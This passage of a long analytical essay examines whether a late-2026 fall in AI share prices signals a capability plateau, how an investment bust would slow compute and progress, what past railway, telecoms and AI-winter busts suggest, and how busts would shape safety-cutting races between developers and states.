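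Investors seem to have treated the news as a problem for the whole industry. SoftBank's shares went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day in Tokyo, and Anthropic's fell 6.9% in early trading in New York. If investors had thought that OpenAI was losing customers to Anthropic, we would expect Anthropic's shares to have risen. However, Anthropic's shares had just reached their highest level since the listing, so some sellers may have been taking profits.

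Anthropic's share price over the previous fortnight suggests that investors still expected AI to improve. dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* gives a price of almost $121 on 3 December, about 45% above the offer price. Anthropic spends heavily to stay ahead of cheaper rivals. If AI stopped improving, those rivals would catch up and Anthropic would have to cut its prices, so investors who expected a plateau would have had good reason to avoid its shares.

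By the morning of 4 December, the four events stood as follows:

| Event | Had it happened? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability plateau | No | New models matched or beat the previous best; METR found rapid gains on checkable tasks |
| Adoption slowdown | No clear sign | The share of American firms using AI was still rising in early October; OpenAI's customers increased their spending less than it expected |
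| Revenue shortfall | Too early to say for the industry; a serious risk at OpenAI | OpenAI's sales were flat for two months and it was making heavy losses; Anthropic was close to breaking even; Nvidia's sales doubled |
| Investment bust | Yes in share prices, mostly not in funding | The chip index had fallen about 40%; OpenAI raised less money than planned; Anthropic raised at least $81 billion; spending plans for 2027 rose |

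The last row needs some qualification. OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion and settled for $1.25 trillion, well above the $852 billion Reuters reported for its March funding round. Investors had become choosier but were still putting in very large sums.

### How much should a crash change our minds?

A fall in prices is some evidence of a plateau if it is more likely to happen during a plateau than otherwise. Bayes' rule tells us how much to change our minds. *The numbers in this example are invented.*

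Before the crash, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has reached a plateau. They think a crash this large would have a 60% chance of happening if it had, and a 30% chance if it had not. After seeing the crash, they should put the chance of a plateau at

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.06 / 0.33 ≈ 18%

If a plateau has a 10% probability before a crash, and a crash is twice as likely with a plateau as without one, the crash raises that probability to about 18%. A crash would have to be nine times as likely with a plateau to raise it to 50%.

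Now suppose the person also learns about the rise in interest rates, the elections, Nvidia's troubles and the debt. If these were equally likely to cause a crash whether or not AI had stalled, the two likelihoods cancel out and the answer goes back to 10%. In practice they may not cancel completely. For example, lenders might be more nervous about AI debt if they had heard that progress was slowing. The answer is then between 10% and 18%, and closer to 10% the better the known causes explain the fall.

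The person should also count the evidence from the laboratories. If test results as good as those of November had a 50% chance of appearing under continued progress but only a 5% chance during a plateau, the probability of a plateau would fall to about 2%, even starting from 18%. This calculation treats the crash and the test results as independent evidence, which is reasonable because the reported causes of the November fall had little to do with the new models.

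A 30% chance of a crash without a plateau is plausible because large falls are common for these shares. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, noted how common they are in a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post warning that AI shares could crash. Nvidia lost more than half its value in 2018 and again in 2022, but AI kept advancing both times, so delaying a forecast of powerful AI because of either fall would have been a mistake.

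The 60% may be too high, because investors can miss a plateau or not care about it. During the year GPT-4 led Epoch's index, when many people thought AI had stopped improving, Nvidia's shares more than tripled as companies rushed to buy chips to train and run models like GPT-4.

### The case for trusting investors

Share prices still deserve attention. Investors lose money when they are wrong, so they have a motive to look for evidence that journalists and academics have missed. Large shareholders also talk to the companies that build and buy AI. If prices crashed without an obvious cause, observers should suspect that some sellers had information that wasn't public.

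Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have developed the most careful argument for using markets to forecast AI, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They look at interest rates instead of share prices. A standard model in economics relates the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, to people's expectations about the future:

real interest rate ≈ ρ + γ × *g* + *x*

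In this formula ρ measures how impatient people are, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, γ measures how much they dislike having a lot in some years and little in others, and *x* is the chance each year that everyone dies. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates. People who think they may not live to spend their savings also want to save less. Real interest rates should therefore rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they think it will make everyone rich or kill everyone.

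Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 1. If people expect growth of 2% a year and no extinction, the real rate is 3%. Expected growth of 10% a year would raise it to 11%, and a 5% yearly risk of extinction with growth still at 2% would raise it to about 8%. Share prices respond less predictably, because faster growth raises profits but also raises the interest rate, which makes future profits worth less today. The profits might also go to companies that are unlisted or don't exist yet.

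The three economists found that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. When they first made the argument, in 2023, long-term real rates were low, and they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI for decades. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

The argument still applies in late 2026. The yield on ten-year American government bonds was about 5.1% on 3 December. That figure includes inflation, so the real rate must have been a good deal lower, and far below what the model gives for explosive growth. Bond investors do not appear to expect AI to transform the economy within ten years. This is a reason to doubt the shortest forecasts for transformative AI. It also weakens the case that the autumn crash shows investors changing their minds about transformative AI, since most of them may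 never have expected it.

The model also predicts that if investors suddenly came to expect transformative AI, interest rates would rise, which could lower some share prices. We should not see this as what happened in 2026, since the ECB attributes the higher yields to inflation and worries about government debt. But it makes share prices harder to use as a forecast, because a fall could in principle accompany a growing belief in powerful AI.

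Interest rates are also limited as a forecast. Investors can't collect on a winning bet on extinction, and few professionals will bet on events ten years away because they could lose money for the first nine. Investors also don't have access to the laboratories' unreleased models.

In early December, strategists disagreed even about the sell-off itself. According to NDTV Profit's *S&P 500 Muted As Nvidia's Huang Triggers Rotation Out Of Tech*, JPMorgan's thought that it had made shares a better buy and that the case for AI was intact, while Kepler's expected technology shares to be lower by the end of 2027. Between 20 November and 3 December, the Nasdaq regained more than two-fifths of what it had lost since October. Anyone who took the fall as proof that capability had stalled would also have to take this recovery as a sign that progress had partly resumed within a fortnight, which is implausible.

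A fall in AI share prices would be more informative if frontier developers' shares fell much further than those of other technology companies, while interest rates were steady and analysts cut their forecasts for AI sales several years ahead. It would be more informative still if software companies' shares rose because investors no longer expected AI agents to replace their products. Together, these changes would suggest that investors expected AI to stop improving, and it would be worth asking what they had seen. In autumn 2026, by contrast, interest rates rose, analysts raised their profit forecasts, and Anthropic's shares did better than Nvidia's.

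The next useful evidence is due in late January 2027, when the big cloud companies give their spending plans for the year. A deep cut would show that the crash had spread to data-centre investment.

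## Would an investment bust make capability stall?

An investment bust would affect capability mainly through compute. If investors stop paying for bigger data centres, developers will have fewer chips for training and experiments than they otherwise would, and progress should slow. Rough estimates suggest that if spending stayed flat, progress would continue at between a quarter and a little over half of its recent pace. Progress would stop completely only if spending collapsed for years, or if the bust came when researchers were already running out of good ideas.

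### What flat spending would do

Effective compute grows because developers spend more, because chips improve and because algorithms improve. The yearly growth factors multiply:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in chip performance per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute grows 5× a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year. Dividing the first by the second implies that spending grows about 3.4× a year, close to Epoch's 3.5× figure for the cost of training runs. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of its growth from 3× to 60× a year. For a rough calculation, 3× is the safer choice because two methods give about that rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that better algorithms cut the cost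 of running open-weight models to a fixed score by about 3× a year, close to the rate for training.

With these inputs, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15× a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses about 10×, which it describes as conservative.

Now suppose that spending on training stays at today's level. Chips and algorithms still improve, so effective compute grows 1.49 × 3, or about 4.5× a year. That is less than a third of 15, but capability has tended to rise by similar amounts each time effective compute is multiplied by the same factor, so logarithms give a fairer comparison:

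log 4.5 / log 15 ≈ 0.55

Progress would continue at a little over half its recent pace, provided that algorithms kept improving at the old rate. They probably wouldn't, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a way to estimate the effect. It counts compute as two-thirds of the input to research and labour as the rest, and adds up their yearly growth in natural logarithms:

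0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

The 1.3 stands for experiment compute growing 3.7× a year. If spending were flat, better chips would contribute only 0.4, and the total would drop to about 0.55, a little under half its current value. If developers also stopped hiring, it would drop to about a quarter. At half their old pace, algorithms would improve about 1.7× a year instead of 3×.

| Case | Spending | Chips | Algorithms | Effective compute, per year | Pace compared with now |
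|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 3.4× | 1.5× | 3× | 15× | 100% |
| Flat spending, algorithms unaffected | 1× | 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 55% |
| Flat spending, algorithms at half pace | 1× | 1.5× | 1.7× | 2.5× | 34% |
| Flat spending, algorithms at a quarter of their pace | 1× | 1.5× | 1.3× | 2× | 25% |
| Spending halves every year, algorithms at half pace | 0.5× | 1.5× | 1.7× | 1.3× | 9% |

Even in the last case, effective compute grows slightly. With algorithms improving at half pace, spending would have to keep falling by about 60% a year to stop that growth.

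The link between compute and algorithms may be tighter than this. An earlier study estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of that gain by removing innovations from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same quality. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and all of them together saved less than 90%.

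The larger gains came from changes that help more as training runs get bigger. The main one was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which nearly all of today's language models use. In experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Two changes of this kind made up 88% of the gain that could be reconstructed, measured in logarithms. If much of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from using good designs at larger scale, that part of the gain will stop when training runs stop growing.

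This evidence is limited because the largest models tested had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models, so the result depends on a long extrapolation. It also covers pre-training up to 2023, whereas most gains since late 2024 have come from post-training and reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares GPT-5 with Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier. GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Some of that gap may reflect waste at xAI, since the models came from different companies, but it suggests that developers can still advance without always using more training compute.

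A bust would also limit what developers and customers spend on running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that benchmark scores rise more slowly when the price of running the test is held constant. The effect was strong for GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, and much weaker for the coding and competition-maths benchmarks. Some of the reported gains have therefore come from paying for longer answers, and developers and customers with less money could do less of that.

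### Forecasts with less compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizons. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. If training and experiment compute grow together, this gives

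growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + *r*) × growth of compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic. ε is the gain in time horizon from extra training compute when the algorithms stay the same, and *r* is the gain in algorithms from extra experiment compute. ε is about 0.45 by one estimate, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. An estimate for OpenAI puts *r* at about 0.95. If ε stays constant, as the forecast assumes, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

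To test this, they used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms. On a logarithmic chart, time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family, or 95% after they corrected for the larger Llama models having too little training data for their size. They called the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, because it came from only two families and the line flattened slightly at the top.

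They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate on the same tasks, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches the easier ones before the slowdown begins. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

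The dates already look too late. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, just under four doublings away, and at four months per doubling AI would reach it around the middle of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown. There is also reason to doubt the model itself. Time horizons have lengthened faster since 2024 than before, even though training compute has grown at a steady rate of about 5× a year since 2020. Reasoning models seem to have increased the capability gained from each unit of compute, and another new method could do so again.

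Whitfill and colleagues also assume that only compute, not labour, limits research. They point out that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without extra chips. When they allowed for human researchers, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But a bust might barely slow a developer that could run huge numbers of AI researchers at little cost.

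The forecast describes a slowdown that OpenAI planned for even without a bust, and there are other reasons to expect slower growth without one. Epoch AI has estimated that training runs lengthened by about 53% a year, which accounted for part of the past growth in training compute. At that rate, three-month runs would last almost eleven months after three years, and their methods would be out of date by the end. Epoch AI also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to construction time, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. If these estimates are right, a bust in 2027 would remove some growth that would have ended within a few years anyway.

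### Could a bust feed on itself?

In a May 2024 essay, Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, expected a crash to delay powerful AI only modestly, with a 50% fall in share prices adding perhaps a couple of years to his forecast. A reader of his blog thought that AI was unusually exposed, and argued roughly as follows:

1. AI progress comes from exponential growth in compute and in the efficiency of algorithms.
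2. Both depend on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field.
3. A bust would stop investment from growing, and probably discourage people from joining, so AI would improve more slowly.
4. Slower improvement would give investors less reason to come back, so investment would fall further.

The reader contrasted this with the iPhone. In 2017 Apple held more than $250 billion in cash that it had no good way to invest, so a shortage of money would hardly have affected the phones.

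The first three steps fit the arithmetic above. The fourth turns a slowdown into a spiral, and how bad the spiral gets depends on the size of the response. Suppose each cut in investment eventually causes a further cut *g* times as large. An initial cut then adds up to

total cut = initial cut / (1 − *g*)

With *g* at 0.1, an initial cut of 20% becomes 22%. With *g* at 0.5 it becomes 40%, and if *g* reaches 1, investment keeps falling until something else stops it. Nobody has measured *g* for AI.

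Todd agreed that a large and lasting drop in investment would slow AI a lot. But he thought shares could crash without investment falling much, because the big cloud companies have steady income from their other businesses. He admitted that this had become less reassuring since he wrote the essay, as companies were borrowing more to build data centres. He also replied that much of the growth in compute would come from investment already made. If companies cut spending now, the effect might not arrive for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have attracted more investment. The reader had not considered this, and came to think a damaging feedback loop was less likely.

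Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so spending cuts at the start of 2027 would mostly affect the compute available in 2029. This delay gives AI time to produce results that bring investors back, but it doesn't make *g* any smaller. If the results of those two years disappoint, the second round of cuts comes anyway. Past spending also protects future compute less than it seems to. Chips are the most expensive part of a data centre and builders install them last, so a company that runs out of money can leave a finished building without chips.

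The strongest reason to expect a small *g* is that sales don't depend only on new models. Most companies are still working out how to use the ones they have, so revenue could keep rising for years while progress slowed. Competition is the strongest reason to expect a large *g*. If the best models improve more slowly, cheap open-weight models catch up, prices fall, and the companies that pay for frontier training earn less. Since wider adoption helps the whole AI industry but competition hurts the leading developers, a bust might leave AI companies with growing sales and little money for the next frontier model.

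### What survives a bust, and for how long

The table above treats compute as something that developers rent afresh each year, but chips last for years, so the world's stock can grow even when purchases don't. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which means about 13 million were added that year. If buyers had then kept spending at the 2025 level while chips improved by 49% a year, they would have added another 20 million in the first year, doubling the stock. It would then have grown 1.7× and 1.6× in the next two years. Even if buyers had halved their spending, the stock would have grown by half in a year. These figures ignore chips that wear out, but most of the stock is too new for that to matter much at first.

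If an AI company went bankrupt, its lenders would also lose money, but a new owner would probably keep its chips running. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 9 cents an hour, whereas customers have typically paid a couple of dollars an hour to rent an H100-equivalent. Rents could therefore fall a very long way before anyone had a reason to switch the chips off.

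The leading developers would be well placed to take over that capacity. Epoch estimates that the five with the most resources used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20%. Doubling that share would double their compute without any new chips. Such transfers already happen. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The market was tight then, and the price would be much lower after a bust. However, many small data centres can't easily replace one big one for training a frontier model, though they suit experiments and everyday use.

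New chips would get cheaper too. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia earns a relatively high margin. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's latest chips gave about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while one of Google's gave about 5.9 times as much. Google's figure is based on what it paid to have the chip made and Nvidia's on the price to customers, so the gap comes more from profit than from engineering. If demand collapsed, Nvidia could cut its prices a lot and still make money on each chip. But with lower profits, it might spend less on designing its next chips, and chip improvement is one of the two sources of growth that the arithmetic relies on when spending is flat.

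Rich companies could also pay for frontier training through a bust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the compute for a leading training run at about $500 million, and for the next generation at $1–10 billion. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the final run uses only about a tenth of a developer's research compute, so the total for a $10 billion run would be about $100 billion. That is a seventh of the $730 billion that the four largest American cloud companies expect to spend on capital investment in 2026, so they could cut that spending deeply and still afford it. Whether they would want to is less certain, since several of them already have to borrow or draw on savings. According to Realtid, investors now demand more interest on these companies' bonds, especially long-dated ones, than on bonds from other companies with the same credit rating.

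Governments could replace some of the missing money, which would change who was racing. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. That November, OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal guarantee for borrowing to buy chips, then withdrew the remark after criticism. A government that believed it was in a race with China might provide more, but it would have to decide quickly, because a developer can run out of money in months.

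All of these cushions wear out. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, a new chip will offer about seven times as much after five years. The chips that companies bought in 2026 will still run in 2031, but their users will pay for far more electricity and floor space per unit of compute than competitors with new ones. Much of the debt will still be outstanding, as the ECB has warned, so a company might have to replace its chips while still paying for the old ones, at a time when lenders are reluctant to lend.

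Restarting also takes time, because new data centres and chip factories take years to build. If a bust lasted three years and suppliers cancelled their plans, compute could stay scarce for years after the money came back. A short bust might hardly affect the capability of the best systems, because developers would still have their existing chips and planned deliveries, but the effect would grow quickly after the second or third year.

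### Railways, telecoms and the AI winters

Earlier busts suggest that whether a loss of funding stops a technology depends partly on whether the technology needs continued spending to improve and whether it had already stalled before funding fell.

British railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and 1845, and by 1850 they had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. Spending on construction peaked in 1847 at around £44 million, some 7% of national income, then fell by about three-quarters over the next four or five years. About a third of the lines that Parliament authorised were never built. Even so, the network grew from around 2,000 miles in 1843 to over 6,000 in 1850 and about 9,000 in 1860, and the number of passengers more than doubled during the 1850s. Railway technology also kept improving after the crash, since improving it took much less money than laying more track.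 In 1857, for example, engineers laid steel rails at Derby station that lasted for years, where iron ones had worn out in about six months.

The telecoms bust after 2000 is a partial parallel to an AI investment bust. Companies had laid so much fibre-optic cable that by common estimates less than 5% of it was in use in 2002. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt that January with about $12 billion of debt, and two years later investors completed the purchase of 61.5% of the company for $250 million. The fibre stayed in the ground, and internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year. Engineers could also send more data down the same fibre by replacing the equipment at each end.

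The bust did damage the development of that equipment. Lucent, one of the main suppliers, had sales of about $38 billion in 1999 and less than $9 billion in 2003, and it cut its research along with everything else. Suppliers had already demonstrated faster 40-gigabit systems around the time of the crash, but these did not spread through the big networks until the second half of the decade. Suppliers kept advancing the technology, but more slowly, while everyone else benefited from cheap capacity.

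Internet companies had the same experience. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, yet its sales rose from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $3.9 billion in 2002. Its sales growth dropped from 68% in 2000 to 13% in 2001, then rose again in 2002.

The two "AI winters", when funding for AI research collapsed, are the cases sceptics usually have in mind. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had delivered far less than its researchers had promised, and the government then ended most of its support. In the United States the defence research agency DARPA, which had paid for much of the field, also cut its funding. In 1974 it cancelled a speech-recognition programme at Carnegie Mellon University worth $3 million a year. The technology had stalled before these cuts, because programs that solved small puzzles failed on larger ones, where the number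 of possibilities to search grew too fast for the computers of the time.

The second winter began in 1987, when the market for Lisp machines, specialised computers for AI programs, collapsed. Companies had been paying for expert systems, which made decisions by following thousands of rules that staff wrote by hand. These systems were useful in narrow jobs, but they failed in unexpected situations and were expensive to maintain because staff had to keep rewriting the rules. Cheaper general-purpose computers had also become fast enough to run the same software, which helped to destroy the Lisp machine industry.

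Research continued through both winters with much less money. Neural networks were learning to read handwritten digits by 1989, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Hardware that other industries were paying for kept the field's prospects alive. Personal computers and video games made processors steadily cheaper. In 2012, a neural network trained on two gaming chips won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the current boom.

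As in the railway and telecoms busts, the technology was still improving when shares fell in the autumn of 2026. But railways and the internet mostly needed money to expand, whereas frontier AI has needed ever more money to improve. AI also could not rely on another industry to pay for its hardware, because AI data centres are now the main market for the fastest chips. None of the earlier busts involved a technology whose continuing improvement depended so heavily on rising budgets.

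The closest parallel may be the Moon landings, although governments paid for them and no investor lost money. The rockets worked but were extremely expensive. NASA's share of American federal spending fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% by the mid-1970s, the landings ended in 1972, and nobody returned to the surface for more than half a century. Progress can therefore stop for lack of money alone. AI differs from a space programme in that running a finished model costs far less than making it. After a bust, the most capable models would still exist, and it would still be worth someone's while to run them.

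### A slower climb or a halt

We can use Whitfill and colleagues' model to convert the cases in the table into time horizons. At the recent pace, doubling every four months, the horizon lengthens about 22-fold in eighteen months. With flat spending, it would lengthen about 5.6-fold if algorithmic progress were unaffected and about 3-fold if that progress slowed to half its pace. If spending fell by 30% a year, as railway construction did after 1847, the horizon would still almost double. If spending halved every year, it would lengthen only about 1.3-fold, a gain too small to detect given METR's wide confidence intervals.

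A bust on the scale of past ones would therefore probably slow AI progress, which would still be a serious change. At a third of the recent pace, AI would take about three years to make the progress it now makes in one. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post that considers only hardware, projects that training systems will become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and that another 2,000-fold increase will take 22 years once funding can't grow any more. Better algorithms would shorten that wait. If effective compute grew 2.5× a year, it would increase 2,000-fold in a little over eight years.

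A bust could also bring progress to a true halt if it struck when current methods were already reaching their limits. Developers would then need to try many new ideas, most of which would fail, just as they lost the money to try them. This is roughly what happened in the 1970s. Outsiders would find this combination the hardest to recognise, because the lack of money would seem to explain the whole halt.

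The eighteen-month test for a plateau requires developers to be increasing their compute, so a lack of progress during a bust wouldn't meet it. The distinction matters because, if only money was missing, capability should start improving again when funding returns. A tenfold increase in training budgets would equal about ten months of growth at recent rates, and it could come in one step once the data centres were ready. If the methods had reached their limits, more funding would help little. Britain began putting £350 million into its Alvey programme for advanced computing in 1983, ten years after Lighthill's report, but expert systems still reached their limits within a few years.

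## What would each do to competition between developers and states?

Developers that fear losing to a rival may cut safety work, even if they would all prefer to be careful. A plateau, slow adoption and an investment bust would each change the pressure to cut it, sometimes in opposite directions.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Their model uses these variables:

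- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than risk-taking.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

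A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. *e* measures how much worse it is to lose than to win, so it can represent money at stake as well as hostility.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

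*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the result is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity mean less safety.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team:

*s* = Δ / *e*

If the leader took more precautions than this, the second team would find it worthwhile to drop some of its own and overtake. A leader with a small lead therefore takes big risks. With μ set to 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

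| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

According to the paper's abstract, extra teams, extra enmity and extra information can all increase the danger. The full results support this for enmity in every case, but there are exceptions for teams and information. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer if μ is high. With μ at 4 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Having no information is always safest, but full information can be safer than partial information, where each team knows only its own capability. With two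 teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 67% with full information and 78% with partial information.

Nobody has measured μ or *e* for AI, so these percentages only show how the model behaves. The model also assumes a single race with one winner and the same enmity between every pair of teams. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were effectively in the no-information case, because nobody knew which route would work. Developers now publish benchmark scores within hours of a release, so the full-information case, in which the size of the lead matters most, is probably closer to the current situation.

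### A plateau shortens leads and shrinks the prize

Leads in AI development were already short in late 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Dario Amodei's proposals, Amodei wrote that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

A plateau would shorten these leads, because followers would catch up while the leader stalled. Suppose the lead is 0.4 and *e* is 0.8, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the lead halves, safety falls to 0.25. But a plateau would also make winning worth less, since rivals would soon match whatever the winner built. If *e* halves too, safety goes back to 0.5.

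Which effect is larger depends on how long developers expect the plateau to last. If they think it is permanent, they have little left to race for except customers. If they expect a new method to restart progress, the prize is as big as ever and more teams are close enough to win it. But nobody would know which team would find the new method, which would make this second race safer by putting the teams back near the no-information case.

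### Slow adoption makes rivals fight over the same customers

Several developers can do well at once in a fast-growing market. When growth is slow, they more often gain customers by taking them from each other, so *e* rises.

AI developers were already competing hard on price in late 2026, while adoption was still growing. Zvi reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that Anthropic's and Google's $200-a-month plans each allowed more than $10,000 of use at the prices charged to software developers. The gap overstates any loss per subscriber, because most subscribers probably use far less than the limit and those prices include profit. Inc. Russia, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI won back some market share after cutting the prices of its latest models.

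Lower prices leave less money for safety staff, testing and the delays that testing causes. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) calls an unregulated race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that price competition has led any developer to cut safety work. Anthropic said in November that it had done the reverse, moving more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. However, Anthropic had just raised a huge sum on the stock market, so a developer short of money would be a better test.

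Slow adoption could also encourage some kinds of safety work. If companies are slow to use AI because it makes mistakes that nobody notices, a developer that fixes this will win customers. Those customers have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people, such as preventing a model from helping a stranger make a biological weapon.

A developer with weak revenue has to impress investors as well as customers. *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model on 28 October, hours before disappointing results, to counter the impression that it had fallen behind. The article says investors worried both that companies were overspending and that they might fall behind by spending too little. The worry about falling behind pushes developers to hurry, even while the worry about overspending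 makes money scarcer.

### A bust leaves fewer teams and may bring in states

A bust would hurt developers that depend on outside money the most. Some would fail, and richer companies would buy their chips and hire their staff. In the model, having fewer teams lowers the risk in most cases. With *e* at 1 and full information, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

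The benefit could disappear if the survivors are more hostile to each other. In the table, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 face a 45% risk, and two with an enmity of 1 face 42%. So if a bust replaced several commercial competitors with one American and one Chinese developer, each backed by its government, the risk might hardly change.

Governments could become involved as lenders, owners or customers. Chatham House expects that American developers short of money would lay off staff, raise prices and look for defence work. The Pentagon had already given contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. A military customer cares a great deal about beating an adversary, which raises *e*. But a government that funds several developers can make them all follow the same safety rules, which they can't easily agree on among themselves. Amodei says some forms of coordination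 between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

In autumn 2026, investors from the United Arab Emirates were to lead OpenAI's funding round, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026).

### The United States and China after a bust

Chatham House argues that China would be better placed to survive a bust. Its developers draw on state investment, subsidies and private capital, and concentrate on smaller, cheaper open models and practical uses. If American companies retreated to rich customers and government contracts, Chinese ones could sell to everyone else, as China has already done with mobile phones, solar panels and electric cars. Customers would then find it costly to switch, especially where China also built the infrastructure. Chatham House thinks Washington might respond with new export controls on chips,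 but doubts they would work well.

This argument is about who would sell the most AI, and a country can lead in sales without having the best models. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Chinese start-ups have much less access to capital and advanced chips than their American competitors, and have had to compensate with better algorithms and engineering. China's developers are therefore used to working with less money, which would help them in a bust, but they would still have fewer chips.

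A bust could still narrow the gap between American and Chinese developers. Anthropic, which supports tight export controls and would benefit from them, describes compute as America's main advantage and considers Chinese models close behind in quality. A bust would slow the growth of American compute, so American developers would lose part of that advantage unless Chinese spending also fell.

In the race model, the leader is less careful when its lead is narrower. Amodei raised a similar concern in 2025, telling ChinaTalk that he worried about a race in which the United States and China were equally matched. A bust might make AI safer by slowing the United States, but it could also narrow the American lead and make American developers less careful.

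The two governments have also taken a small step towards lowering *e*. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Reuters reported that Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

### Did falling share prices slow anyone down?

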